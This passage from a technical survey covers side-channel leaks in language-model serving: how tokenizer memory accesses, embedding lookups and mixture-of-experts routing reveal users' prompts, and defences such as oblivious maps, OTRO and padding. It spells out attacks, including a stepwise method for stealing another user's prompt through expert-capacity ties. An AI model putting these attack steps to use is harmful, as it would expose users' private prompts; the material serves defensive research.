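Floating-point timing is a third exclusion. It matters more for hashing than for a scan, because hashing calculates with floating-point data derived from the token ID, while a scan only copies numbers. Subnormal numbers are unlikely to affect timing in the first layer, because with m at one million every zᵢ has a magnitude of at least 10⁻⁶. But the ReLU functions between the layers produce zeros in different places for different tokens, which could affect timing on a processor whose matrix unit runs faster on zeros.

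The hash step could also break the third constant-time rule. Umar and colleagues show that it has no secret-dependent addresses or branches, but `mod` may compile to a variable-time division. Since pᵢ and m are fixed, a programmer could replace the division with multiplications and shifts.

### Larger language models

Nobody appears to have published a test of deep hash embedding in a language model larger than GPT-2 medium. Umar and colleagues timed the embedding step alone for vectors of up to 8,192 numbers and found that hashing was the fastest protected method for large batches. They did not train a model with vectors that large, so hashing's effect on quality at that size is unknown.

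The extra computation should not be an obstacle. If the hash network keeps the same proportions, it has 14d² weights, while a layer of a GPT-2-style model has about 12d². Hashing would therefore take roughly as much computation as one extra layer, adding about 5% for GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, and about 1.5% for a model with 80 layers.

In a model that large, hashing may be unnecessary. With 80 layers, d = 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the hash network would need about 940 million multiplications per token, and a one-hot multiplication about 1,050 million. The one-hot method returns the exact original row and requires no retraining. It has to read the whole table for each token unless it processes many tokens together, so it suits prefill better than decode for a single user. These are estimates from operation counts, and real timings could differ considerably.

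For reasons unrelated to side channels, Bochkov (2026), in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, replaced the input table in larger models, of about 1.7 billion parameters. Their input was the token ID written as 16 binary digits, repeated to fill the vector, which a program can compute without a table. The four models with such codes scored 42.3–44.5% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, while a model with a learned table scored 47.7%. The loss is noticeable, but deep hash embedding gives its dense layers a richer code. Bochkov's software still fetches the digits from a small table, so it would leak as written. Scanning that table would read 128 times fewer numbers than scanning a full embedding table.

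Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, computes each vector from the bytes that spell the token, then applies one learned layer. For a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the program stores 4.5 MB of spellings instead of a 2.15 GB embedding table. It would still have to fetch each spelling obliviously, but scanning 4.5 MB is far more practical than scanning 2.15 GB. In a controlled comparison at 124 million parameters, the method gave a 2.5% lower validation loss than a table, although the model had more trainable parameters in total because it could not share weights between input and output. Shravan has released models of up to 120 billion parameters that use the method, but no matching versions that use a table.

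Hashing protects the token only if the hash values are used in a calculation rather than as table addresses. *MultiHashFormer* (2026) uses several hash functions to choose rows from shared tables, so the addresses still depend on the token. DeepSeek's Engram module hashes short sequences of tokens and uses the results to look up additional embeddings. *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (Lim and Chieu, 2026) adapts it to work across tokenizers. A model with such a module has more secret-dependent addresses to hide than one with a single embedding table, and each additional address can reveal information about several tokens.

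## Can a tokenizer run without revealing the prompt?

A tokenizer that runs on the server needs its own protection. It does almost no arithmetic; it splits text, looks up the pieces in tables and branches on what it finds, so nearly every step depends on the prompt. It also usually runs on the CPU, where the operator can observe memory accesses, even when the model runs on a protected GPU.

### Byte-pair encoding

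Most current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). *LLBPE* (Kovilur, Shekar and Azad, 2026) describes its two phases. In the training phase, a program starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text into a new token. It adds a rule for each new token to a merge table, and the rule's position in the table is its rank.

In the encoding phase, the tokenizer first splits a prompt into words, numbers and punctuation. Within each piece it looks up every adjacent pair in the merge table, joins the pair with the lowest rank, and repeats until no pair has a rule. Lee and colleagues use the word "BPE" as an example, with `_` standing for the space before it:

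| Pass | Pieces | Pairs looked up | Pair joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `_` `B` `P` `E` | `_`+`B`, `B`+`P`, `P`+`E` | `_`+`B` (rank 426) |
| 2 | `_B` `P` `E` | `_B`+`P`, `P`+`E` | `P`+`E` (rank 1687) |
| 3 | `_B` `PE` | `_B`+`PE` | None |

The word becomes two tokens, `_B` and `PE`.

Tokenizers usually store their tables as hash tables. A hash function turns a string or pair into a bucket number, and the program reads the entries in that bucket until it finds a match. Looking up the same string accesses the same memory addresses for as long as the server program runs.

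In the example, the addresses from the first pass reveal the letters, and those from the second reveal which pair the tokenizer joined, because the program would look up `_B`+`P` only if `_` and `B` had merged. The merge rules are public, so an observer who knows where each entry is stored can replay the merges and recover every token.

### Prompts recovered from a confidential virtual machine

Hornetz and colleagues tested how much of a prompt these accesses reveal. Their attacker controlled the host of a TDX virtual machine running llama.cpp, knew the model's vocabulary, and had already located the tokenizer's entries in memory. Locating the entries took about six hours for Llama 3.2, and the locations stayed valid until the server program restarted.

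The victim processed 500 one-sentence questions from a public dataset, each only once. A separate language model then picked out the question from the recovered strings. Similarity is one minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text.

| Model | Vocabulary | Average similarity | Recovered perfectly | Below 50% similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 128,256 | 91.5% | 287 of 500 | 26 of 500 |
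| Gemma 3 1B | 262,144 | 94.2% | 316 of 500 | 14 of 500 |

A second test used 500 invented customer profiles as prompts. The attacker recovered the card number, expiry date and security code together in 79.2% of profiles with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma.

The virtual machine had a single processor core, which makes tracing easier than on a busy server that tokenizes several prompts at once. The model also ran on the CPU, but that did not help the attacker, who observed only the tokenizer. Tokenizing a question under observation took 62 ms on average with Llama and 346 ms with Gemma, so a user would hardly notice the delay.

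A secret vocabulary would defeat the attack as tested, but companies often build private models by fine-tuning public ones and keep the public tokenizer. Gao and colleagues note that most vendors do not treat tokenizers as secret. Changing the hash function at each restart also gives little protection, because an attacker who can submit prompts can locate the entries again.

### An oblivious map

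The direct remedy is an oblivious map, a table that finds entries by key and whose accesses look the same for every key. Hornetz and colleagues stored Llama 3.2's whole vocabulary in an existing oblivious map built on tree ORAM and timed lookups for 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text on one core of a desktop processor. The map was 52 to 369 times slower than an ordinary hash table, but a lookup still took only microseconds.

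The map needs keys of a fixed size, and Llama's longest token has 128 bytes. Limiting keys to 32 bytes would exclude 3,976 tokens, but these make up only 0.0018% of the tokens in the Wikipedia text. With 8-byte keys, the excluded share rises to 10%.

Lee and colleagues instead measured a complete tokenizer, the one for Llama 3.1, with several kinds of protection:

| Design | Slowdown of the tokenizer |
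|---|---|
| Tree ORAM (Circuit ORAM) | 19.3 times |
| Square-root ORAM | 114.1 times |
| Square-root ORAM, without the rebuilding | 3.6 times |
| Tokenizer moved to the GPU | 631.7 times |

Tokenizing normally takes 3–10% of the time to first token (TTFT), so a slower tokenizer increases TTFT by a smaller factor than it increases tokenizing time. Even so, tree ORAM made TTFT 3.1 times as long on average. Square-root ORAM without its rebuilding would add only 18% to TTFT.

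### How OTRO hides the rebuilding

Square-root ORAM is slow mainly because it has to periodically rebuild, or reshuffle, its table. OTRO, Lee and colleagues' system, still reshuffles the table but does so without making the user wait.

A tokenizer can run without revealing the prompt because it only reads its tables. The server can therefore keep a pool of identical copies, each shuffled with its own secret key, without having to send changes to every copy. After a copy has handled a fixed number of lookups, the next one takes over and the server reshuffles the used copy in the background. The switch depends only on the number of lookups, so it reveals nothing about their content.

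For each lookup, OTRO computes a keyed hash of the string or pair entirely in the processor's registers, so the computation causes no memory access. The hash gives the number of a bucket with room for 16 entries. A second keyed function, also computed in registers, turns that number into the bucket's position in the current copy, so OTRO needs no position map. The vocabulary and the merge rules share one table, so an observer cannot tell which one the program is using.

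OTRO also uses a stash of 16,000 blocks, compared with the standard √N = 639 for Llama's table. Scanning the larger stash takes about 2 microseconds, roughly 20 times as long as scanning the standard one, but each copy lasts 25 times as long before it needs a rebuild.

A long prompt can still use up copies faster than the server replaces them. Llama's tokenizer averages 17.7 lookups per word, so 100,000 words need 1.77 million lookups, or 111 copies. To avoid keeping that many, OTRO splits the prompt into chunks (1,024 words each in the Llama serving tests). While the GPU runs prefill on one chunk, the CPU tokenizes the next and rebuilds used copies. The tokens are the same as when the whole prompt is tokenized at once. With chunking, 29 copies are enough for Llama, 26 for Qwen3-8B and 40 for Gemma-3-12B.

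ORAM does not hide the number of lookups, which can differ between prompts of equal length because they can need different numbers of merges. Finally, therefore, OTRO adds dummy lookups until the total reaches a multiple of a public number, 1,600 for Llama. Lee and colleagues tested this on 20,000 real prompts, where identifying one takes log₂ 20,000 ≈ 14.3 bits. The length in bytes alone revealed 8.75 bits. The exact number of lookups revealed a further 3.94 bits, which left about three candidates. The padded number revealed only 0.01 bits beyond the length, which left about 46.

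### Speed and memory

Lee and colleagues ran OTRO in a TDX virtual machine with an H100 GPU. For prompts of 2,000 words, the time to first token (TTFT) was 1.8 to 2.1 times what it was without protection. The GPU can't start until the first chunk is ready, so the user has to wait for that chunk. At the 280,000 lookups per second that the published figures imply for Llama, 1,024 words take about 65 ms. The TTFT was still only about 260 ms.

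For long prompts the extra delay disappeared, except with the smallest model. The table compares how fast the server could rebuild copies with how fast a 100,000-word prompt used them. Each usage rate is the number of copies the prompt needs divided by the unprotected TTFT.

| Model | Copies rebuilt per second | Copies used per second | Unprotected TTFT | TTFT with OTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 7.0 | 15.8 s | 2.4% shorter |
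| Qwen3-8B | 30.8 | 6.0 | 18.5 s | 2.4% shorter |
| Gemma-3-12B | 13.6 | 10.4 | 11.1 s | 4.1% shorter |
| Gemma-3-4B | 13.6 | 25.9 | 4.4 s | 40–90% longer beyond 16,000 words |

Gemma-3-4B processes prompts so quickly that the server cannot rebuild copies in time. A faster GPU would cause the same problem for the larger models, unless the CPU were also faster or ran more rebuilding threads.

OTRO's TTFT was shorter than the unprotected baseline's because only OTRO tokenized in chunks. An unprotected tokenizer could also use chunks. This would save at most about 4% of Llama's TTFT at 100,000 words, the share spent on tokenizing, and OTRO would then be up to about 2% slower than the baseline. Lee and colleagues also switched off the tokenizer's cache of already merged words in every configuration, because cache hits depend on the prompt. An ordinary tokenizer may therefore be faster than their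 baseline.

With many simultaneous users, OTRO's throughput at full load was at most 2% lower than the unprotected system's. At the lightest load tested with 4,000-word prompts, the slowest 1% of requests took about 490 ms (27.7%) longer to produce their first token. At the heaviest loads the increase was only 3–4%, because requests spent most of their time queueing.

The copies take 1.2 to 2.4 GB of memory, depending on the model, and rebuilding appears to need another 1.6 to 2.9 GB temporarily. Tree ORAM with the same addressing method would need only 56 to 112 MB. A few extra gigabytes are manageable on a server (the test machine had 300 GB) but might not be on a phone or laptop.

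### Turning tokens back into text

The server also converts each generated token ID into text, usually by using the ID as an index into an array of strings. Hornetz and colleagues expected this step to leak too but did not test it. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) has since reconstructed the output of locally run models from cache traces. Serving software converts each token as soon as the model produces it, and the array sits in the CPU's memory even when the model is on a GPU.

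This step is much easier to protect because it needs only one lookup per token. In Lee and colleagues' load tests, the model took around 100 ms to produce each token, while an oblivious lookup takes microseconds. They used an ordinary Circuit ORAM, which needs 50 to 68 MB, and padded every string to the length of the longest so that entry sizes reveal nothing. The time between tokens rose by no more than about 2%.

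A linear scan might also be fast enough. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, which take up 33 MB at 256 bytes each. A processor core that reads 10 GB per second could scan them in about 3 ms.

### Two verdicts on the cost of ORAM

On their project page, Hornetz and colleagues describe oblivious tokenization as having "acceptable performance overhead". Lee and colleagues cite the same overhead, a slowdown of 52 to 369 times, as evidence that the method is impractical.

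The main reason for the disagreement is the length of the prompts. Suppose that an oblivious lookup takes 10 microseconds and that each word needs 17.7 lookups, as with Llama 3.1:

| Prompt | Lookups | Time for lookups | Unprotected TTFT on the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 354 | 3.5 ms | – |
| 2,000 words | 35,400 | 0.35 s | 0.13 s |
| 100,000 words | 1.77 million | 17.7 s | 15.8 s |

Hornetz and colleagues considered short questions and compared the lookup time with the time for the whole inference, so a delay of a few milliseconds was negligible. They say large queries would need a more efficient method. Lee and colleagues tested prompts of 2,000 to 100,000 words and looked at the time to first token on a fast GPU, which is much harder to keep short.

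The slowdown figures also measure different things. The 52- to 369-fold slowdown is for isolated lookups, while the 19.3-fold slowdown is for a whole tokenizer, which does other work that ORAM does not slow down. Lee and colleagues had also tuned their tree ORAM.

Their load test also shows that lookups from different users have to wait for one another, because tree ORAM handles only one at a time. With 4,000-word prompts, a server using Hornetz and colleagues' design completed about 0.85 requests per second however many arrived, compared with 4.4 for OTRO. The oblivious map would therefore suit a service that handles short questions from a few users, but not one that processes long documents for many.

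### What OTRO leaves exposed

Lee and colleagues prove that any two runs with the same number of lookups produce traces that an observer of cache lines cannot feasibly tell apart. The proof covers only the table lookups. An observer can still learn from several other things:

- **Length in bytes.** In the set of 20,000 prompts, length alone narrowed most prompts above 500 bytes to about two candidates. An operator who suspects that a user is submitting one of a known set of documents could often tell which. Padding requests to standard sizes would reduce this leak.
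- **The merge loop.** The tokenizer merges each word in a small buffer, and its accesses there can reveal the word's length and its number of tokens.
- **One branch.** When OTRO compares a key with the entries in a bucket, it branches on the result. The branch does not show up in cache lines, but an attacker who can observe the branch predictor might detect it. Lee and colleagues say that a conditional move would fix this.
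- **Timing.** They exclude instruction timing and total processing time from their guarantee.

The merge loop can leak the sequence of word lengths, which carries more information than the total length of the input. Lee and colleagues consider the loop harmless because the total length is already public. If each word's length carried only 2 bits, 20 words could carry up to 40 bits, more than the 14.3 needed to identify one of 20,000 prompts. It is unclear how much of the sequence an observer could recover, since the buffer occupies only a few cache lines. A fixed-size buffer with masked updates would close the leak, but Lee and colleagues leave this to future work.

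The proof also doesn't cover the initial splitting of the text. Tokenizers normally do this with regular expressions, which branch on whether each character is a letter, a digit, a space or punctuation. Those branches could reveal where words begin and end, even if every later lookup is oblivious.

### Running the tokenizer on the GPU

If the host cannot observe addresses inside a GPU, moving the tokenizer there would hide the lookups without ORAM. The slowdown of 631.7 times may be due more to one implementation than to GPUs in general. *GPUTOK* (Kadamba and Jaisankar, 2026) ran GPT-2's merge rules on a consumer GPU and compared its speed with that of tiktoken, OpenAI's fast CPU tokenizer. The GPU was slower for 256 tokens (5.0 ms against 1.9 ms) but faster for about 4,000 tokens (14.5 ms against 22.1 ms).

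The design was intended to be fast, and it would still leak the prompt. The CPU looks up each byte of the text in a 256-entry table before the GPU starts merging, so the operator could observe the text during the lookup.

Splitting the text is harder to move to a GPU. *BlockBPE* (You, 2025) found that this step took up to 75% of a CPU tokenizer's time and that its branching suits GPUs poorly. The paper's GPU tokenizer omits the step. This made little or no difference on three of four benchmarks, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 78.1% to 22.4% because the tokenizer divided numbers differently from the way the model had learned.

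Kovilur and colleagues keep the splitting step but run it before the text reaches the GPU, using a scan whose path depends on the text. Their merging is very fast, at up to 370 MB per second, but its output matches a standard tokenizer's only 96–99% of the time. None of these three designs runs the whole tokenizer, including splitting, on the GPU. To keep the text hidden, a service would need to do that or use an oblivious splitter on the CPU.

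### Tokenizing on the user's device

The user's own device could instead tokenize the prompt and send encrypted token IDs, as Umar and colleagues assume. The cloud operator then has no tokenizer to observe. The device could also turn the reply back into text, so the server wouldn't need a detokenizer. This approach needs no ORAM and little computing power, and most tokenizers are public. You notes that developers already run tiktoken locally to count tokens before sending a request.

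The server still has to protect the embedding lookup. The device could do that lookup too, but it would need the embedding table, which takes about 1 GB for 128,000 tokens with 4,096 two-byte numbers each. It would also send 8 KB per token instead of 4 bytes.

If a user's device sends token IDs instead of text, the user could insert special tokens that mark the start of a system instruction, which a server-side tokenizer would normally prevent. The server can reject these tokens by comparing each ID with the few forbidden values, and this check is easy to make oblivious. Each device also needs the right tokenizer for the model, since an outdated copy could make answers worse without causing an error.

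The approach works less well when the service needs the text itself. A safety filter that searches for phrases, or a tool that sends a query to a search engine, would have to turn the tokens back into text on the server. Protecting that conversion adds little overhead, but the software that then reads the text would also need to be data-oblivious.

The customer's device also has side channels, and a spy program like Gao and colleagues' might observe a local tokenizer. Tokenizing locally is still a good choice for a customer whose main concern is the cloud operator, because any program on the device that can read the screen or keyboard already has access to the prompt.

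## What can be done when only part of the model runs for each token?

An oblivious tokenizer and embedding lookup hide which tokens a prompt contains, but the later layers of some models expose them again. In a mixture of experts (MoE), a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. This saves most of the arithmetic, but the text then determines which code and weights the computer uses. Data-oblivious execution forbids this, so every remedy loses some of the saving.

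In an MoE layer, the experts replace the single feed-forward network. The router gives each expert a score for the current token, and the software runs only the k experts with the highest scores. If x is the token's vector and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the layer computes

y = Σᵢ gᵢ·Eᵢ(x)

where the weight gᵢ is zero for every expert outside the top k. As in an embedding lookup, the software skips the zero terms, so an observer who sees which terms it skipped knows which experts it chose.

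### Recovering text from expert choices

In *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tested how much text can be recovered from a model's expert choices. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model with 24 MoE layers that each send a token to 4 of 32 experts. They ran it on 100 million tokens of web text, recorded the choices, and trained a second network to reconstruct the text from them. On new passages of 32 tokens, this decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler decoder that treated each token separately recovered 63.1%, so using neighbouring tokens helps a great deal.

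There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts out of 32. By the log₂ N bound, the choices at all 24 layers can therefore carry at most

24 × log₂ 35,960 ≈ 363 bits per token

Naming one of the 201,088 tokens in the vocabulary takes only 17.6 bits. The upper bound on the information in the expert selections is loose because it assumes that every set of experts is equally likely and that selections in different layers are independent. Nuriyev and Kulp lowered it to 206 bits by measuring how often each set occurs. This is still an upper bound because it counts information shared between layers more than once and includes some information about the surrounding text rather than the token.

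Nuriyev and Kulp assume that the attacker already has a complete record of the choices at every layer. They tested the decoder only on the model it was trained on, and they have not systematically tested longer passages.

### How well can an observer see the choices?

*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) obtained the expert choices from real hardware. Its main target was DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which uses 6 of 64 experts in each of 26 layers. The attacker runs a program on the same machine as the victim, and the two share the model's software library.

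On a CPU, the attacker asks the operating system to move the first memory page of every expert to disk. After the model generates one token, the attacker times how long each page takes to read. A page that reads quickly belongs to an expert the model just used. On a GPU, the attacker clears the translation lookaside buffer, a cache of recently used address translations, and looks for experts whose addresses have returned to it.

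| Measurement | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Active experts identified on a quiet machine | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| Active experts identified with four competing workloads | 81.8% | 68.4% |
| Reply tokens recovered on a quiet machine | 92.8% | 82.5% |

Experts are easy to spot without seeing individual cache lines because each one here has 8.65 million weights and covers thousands of memory pages. Recovering the text is harder if the attacker has trained on a different kind of text. With a perfect record of which experts were chosen, accuracy on general replies fell from 93.6% to between 68% and 72% when the training text was medical or financial.

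Prefill exposes less than decode because the software groups the prompt's tokens by expert and runs each expert once. The attacker sees only the load, meaning how many tokens each expert received, but this can still reveal private information. When short medical records followed a known template, the loads identified the illness, out of 116 possibilities, with 99.8% accuracy. For short free-form descriptions, accuracy was only 56.5%, even with a perfect record of the loads.

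Models with fewer experts leak less. TinyMixtral uses 2 of 4 experts in each of 12 layers, and a perfect record of its loads was enough to identify the illness in 47.3% of templated prompts and 9.5% of free-form ones. By the same counting as before, it can leak at most 31 bits per token, compared with 680 for DeepSeek-V2 Lite.

*GATEBLEED* (2025) reports inferring the router's choice of expert with 100% accuracy on a processor with Intel's matrix unit. However, its test model had only two experts, and one was deeper than the other, so they needed different amounts of computation. The experts in a layer are usually the same size, which should make this method much less effective.

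The GPU attacks in *MoEcho* require the attacker to run a program on the victim's GPU. Giving a confidential virtual machine a GPU to itself prevents this. If the GPU's own memory is trusted, as Lee and colleagues assume, the host also cannot see which experts the GPU reads.

This protection fails if some experts are kept elsewhere. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) describes systems that store all the experts in CPU memory and only some on the GPU. When the router picks a missing expert, the system either copies its weights to the GPU or runs it on the CPU. Encryption hides the weights during the copy, but the host can still see the timing and size of each transfer. Running an expert on the CPU exposes its memory addresses directly. Models spread over several GPUs have a similar weakness, because an observer who knows where each expert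 is stored can infer the router's choices from which GPU is busy.

### Running every expert

The simplest remedy is to run all the experts for every token and multiply the unwanted outputs by zero. If the code also picks the top k scores with conditional moves, the trace is the same for every token. For gpt-oss-20b, which normally uses 4 of its 32 experts per token, this takes 8 times the expert arithmetic.

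Running every expert slows the whole model by less than it slows the expert layers, because attention and the other layers do not change. *CipherGenome* (Yang and Liu, 2026) describes a model of DNA sequences that uses 2 of 8 experts for each token. The experts account for 85.7% of the arithmetic in its linear layers, so running all eight would take 1 + 3 × 0.857 ≈ 3.6 times as much linear-layer arithmetic.

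Arithmetic is also not always what limits the speed. During decode, a GPU often spends more time reading weights than multiplying by them. Suppose that a server decodes one token for each of 32 users together, and that the router chooses 4 of 32 experts uniformly and independently. A given expert is then idle with probability

(28/32)³² ≈ 1.4%

On average, fewer than one of the 32 experts is idle, so an ordinary server already reads nearly all the weights. Running every expert on all 32 tokens would use each weight 32 times instead of an average of four. An H100 can do roughly 300 multiplications in the time it takes to read one 16-bit weight from memory, so the extra arithmetic should mostly fit into time the GPU would otherwise spend waiting for memory.

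By this estimate, running every expert could add almost no time to decode with medium-sized batches. Decode would be much slower for a single user, because the server would have to read eight times as many expert weights for each token. Prefill would also be much slower, because the server uses each weight for hundreds or thousands of tokens and arithmetic limits the speed.

### Padding the load

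Nearly all experts are active in a batch, so knowing which ones are active reveals little, but each expert's load, the number of tokens it receives, can still reveal information. In the 32-token example, each expert receives 4 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The loads in one layer can carry up to about 94 bits about the batch, or 3 bits per token, compared with 15 bits for a token observed alone. Other users' tokens add noise, but an attacker who submitted most of them could subtract their effect.

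Yang and Liu measured this leak and the effect of padding. In their protocol, the user's device runs the router and sends encrypted tokens to servers that hold the experts, so the servers see only how many tokens each expert receives. Yang and Liu tried to identify from these counts which of 16 organisms a sequence of 1,024 tokens came from. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

| Padding | Data sent, relative to the first row | Organism identified |
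|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 54.9% |
| Every expert padded to the busiest in its layer | 1.38 | 8.9% |
| The same, with loads counted in steps of 16 tokens | 0.95 | 25.0% |
| Room for every token at every expert | 2.71 | No information left |

The version without padding already rounds each load up to a multiple of 256 tokens, so the third version can send less data than the first. This rounding is also why leaving room for every token requires 2.71 times as much, rather than the 4 times expected when each token uses 2 of 8 experts.

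Padding every expert's load to match the busiest expert's reveals only that maximum load for each layer. In the 32-token example, the busiest expert typically receives about 8 tokens, so this padding would double the expert arithmetic instead of multiplying it by eight. Under uniform routing, larger batches have more even loads and need proportionally less padding. Tokens in real text spread less evenly, since those on the same subject tend to go to the same experts.

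### Fixed capacity and other users' tokens

A server can hide even the busiest expert's load by giving every expert the same fixed number of places. In the 32-token example, 8 places per expert again doubles the expert arithmetic. About 0.5% of token-to-expert assignments would not fit, and skewed routing would raise that share. Servers usually drop the assignments that don't fit, so the affected token passes through the layer without that expert's contribution.

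Dropping tokens slightly harms the answers, and it creates a new leak. Whether a token fits depends on the other tokens in the batch, so one user's input can change another user's output. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, used this to read another user's prompt. They attacked expert-choice routing, in which the software gives each expert the K highest-scoring tokens in the batch and

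K = (tokens in the batch) × γ / (number of experts)

where γ is the average number of experts per token.

The attacker recovers the prompt one token at a time. To find the next token, the attacker:

1. fills an expert's places with chosen text until only one is left;
2. submits a copy of the part of the prompt already recovered, followed by a guess at the next token;
3. sends the batch twice, swapping the order of the victim's text and the copy.

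If the guess is wrong, the two tokens have different scores, and the higher-scoring one gets the last place in both runs. If the guess is right, the scores are equal and the software breaks the tie by position in the batch. Swapping the order then changes the attacker's own output, which confirms the guess.

The attack recovered 4,833 of 4,838 secret tokens, with an average of about 100 queries per token. The conditions were very favourable to the attacker. Yona and colleagues attacked only the first two layers of the Mixtral model, which they had switched to expert-choice routing, and they rounded the router's weights to make ties more likely. The secrets were common English words, spelled one letter per token. The attacker had a copy of the model, controlled the order of the batch, and could have the victim's text processed repeatedly. An attacker on a busy commercial service would have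 few of these advantages.

Data-oblivious code would not stop this attack, because the information leaks through the model's output even if every memory access and every duration is the same.

Reserving separate places for each request would prevent one user's tokens from displacing another's. This is practical in prefill, where a long prompt can fill its own places reasonably well. In decode, however, each request contributes only one token per step, and guaranteeing that token a place at whichever experts the router picks means reserving a place at every expert, which is the same as running them all.

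### Moving tokens to experts

Even with fixed loads, copying each token's vector into its expert's group reveals which tokens go to which expert. Oblivious sorting can hide this. The software labels each vector with its expert's number, adds dummy vectors to fill the empty places, and sorts everything by label in a fixed sequence of comparisons and swaps. It then runs the experts on groups of equal size and sorts the results back into their original order.

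In the 32-token example with 8 places per expert, there are 128 real vectors and up to 256 dummies, which fit into a 512-entry sort. A standard sorting network puts each entry through 9 × 10 / 2 = 45 comparisons. Each vector in Yang and Liu's model has 3,072 numbers, so the sort handles about 140,000 numbers per entry, while running one expert on one token takes 75 million multiplications. A few such sorts would add roughly 1% to the expert arithmetic, although sorting mostly moves data and could take a larger share of the time on a GPU.

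Using Path ORAM to fetch an expert's weights obliviously would move more data than reading every expert. With four blocks per bucket, it moves 2 × 4 × log₂ 32 = 40 blocks to fetch one of 32. ORAM works best with many small items, while an MoE layer has a few very large ones.

*SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selects weights another way, for inference on encrypted data. The server multiplies each expert's weight matrix by an encrypted 1 or 0 and adds the results to get an encrypted copy of the chosen expert. It then runs only that expert. This made inference 1.3 to 3.8 times faster than earlier encrypted protocols. Inside a TEE, the method would save no computation for a single token, because multiplying every weight by 1 or 0 takes about as much work as running every expert.

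Nobody appears to have published measurements of oblivious MoE inference for a language model in an enclave or on a GPU. The closest results all come from encrypted computation. *CryptoMoE* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) hides the routing by balancing the experts' loads. It reports 2.8 to 3.5 times lower latency than a dense baseline, with little loss of accuracy, on three language models with 6.9 to 16.4 billion parameters. In Yang and Liu's system, padding every expert's load to match the busiest expert's raised the time for 1,024 tokens from 6.85 to 8.23 seconds, compared with 1.33 seconds for an unprotected version.

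These results show that padding can keep much of the benefit of sparsity. They do not show the overhead of padding in a TEE, because encryption dominates the running time. The estimates above for running every expert and for sorting still need to be tested on real hardware.

### Noise and random order

Adding noise to the expert choices takes less computation than hiding them completely. Nuriyev and Kulp replaced a random share of the recorded choices with random experts. The decoder recovered fewer tokens as the share grew, but the noise did not eliminate the leak. A decoder can tolerate many errors because it can use 24 layers of choices and the neighbouring tokens. A real service would have to add the noise to the routing, which would also change the model's answers. Nuriyev and Kulp left measuring the resulting loss of quality to future work.

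Ding and colleagues suggest running the experts in a random order, though they did not test it. This should confuse an attacker who identifies experts by their position in a sequence of timings, but not one who checks which experts' memory pages the model has used.

They also suggest restricting access to GPU performance counters, which report the number of threads that each expert uses. This would not stop *PolicySniff* (2026), which infers an AI agent's authorisation setting from the way experts run on a shared GPU, without reading any counters. Some operators may also want the counters, because *RouteScan* (2026) uses the thread counts to detect harmful requests. That check would no longer work if every expert always had the same load.

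### Choosing neurons within a layer

TENNOR, the training system by Qu and colleagues, makes a finer kind of sparsity oblivious. It trains networks with a very wide output layer, in which each neuron stands for one label and only a few neurons matter for any input. To find those few, it uses locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar vectors into the same bucket. An ordinary program would hash the input and open the matching buckets, which would reveal information about the input. TENNOR proceeds as follows:

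1. It hashes every input in the batch and makes a list of requested buckets, with the same number of requests for each input.
2. It places the requests in an oblivious hash table.
3. It reads every bucket of neurons in a fixed order. Each bucket has the same size, and conditional selection copies its contents to the requests that match.
4. It sorts the requests back into order, trains on the neurons they now contain, and writes the updated neurons back by the same route.

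The system therefore reads the whole layer every time and saves only arithmetic. Oblivious sorting takes most of the running time. To save memory, TENNOR replaces the 50 hash tables of an earlier design with one table and also searches neighbouring buckets, with almost no loss of accuracy.

TENNOR was far faster than the Path ORAM version, but a plain dense layer is also oblivious and may be much faster than either. The largest network tested has 325,056 output neurons with 128 inputs each. For a batch of 32, a dense forward pass needs 1.3 billion multiplications, and training needs about three times as many, or 4 billion. Qu and colleagues estimate that their proposed front end, which computes on every input feature and does 6.6 billion multiplications on the same dataset, would add at most about 1.1 seconds per batch. At that rate, a dense output layer would take around a second per batch,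 while TENNOR takes 26 minutes.

TENNOR shows that adaptive sparsity can be oblivious, but for a layer of this size, hiding the selection seems to take far more work than the selection saves. MoE layers are better suited to oblivious selection because each choice determines whether millions of multiplications, rather than 128, are needed.

### Early exit and sparse attention

Other methods of skipping work raise the same problem. *SparSEEty* (2026) describes an attack that extracts tokens from serving systems that exploit sparsity.

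A model with early exit stops before its last layer once its confidence score for the next token is high enough. If a 24-layer model can stop after any layer, the stopping point reveals up to log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits per token, and an observer may be able to learn it from timing alone. Running the remaining layers and discarding their results hides the stopping point but saves no computation. A service could instead fix the number of layers in advance for each position in the reply. This would save computation without leaking information through the stopping point, but the model could no longer use more layers for difficult tokens.

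Sparse attention skips parts of the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. In some designs, the model scores the earlier tokens and reads only the entries that seem most relevant. If it picks 16 of 256 blocks of entries, the choice can carry up to 83 bits of information per layer. Those bits show which parts of a text are related, so they are probably harder to turn back into words than expert choices are.

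Reading the whole cache and masking the unwanted entries hides which ones the model uses. If the model needs 2,000 of 100,000 entries, this reads 50 times as many as necessary. Path ORAM would move even more data, about 133 entries for each one it fetches, or 266,000 in total. It would move less than a full read only if the model needed fewer than about 750 entries.

A model can skip work without revealing anything about the text if the pattern of skipping is fixed. For example, some models have layers in which each token attends only to the most recent few thousand tokens. The skipped entries depend only on position, which is already public. The drawback is that such a layer cannot attend directly to a relevant passage further back.

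## Can the length and pace of generated text be hidden?

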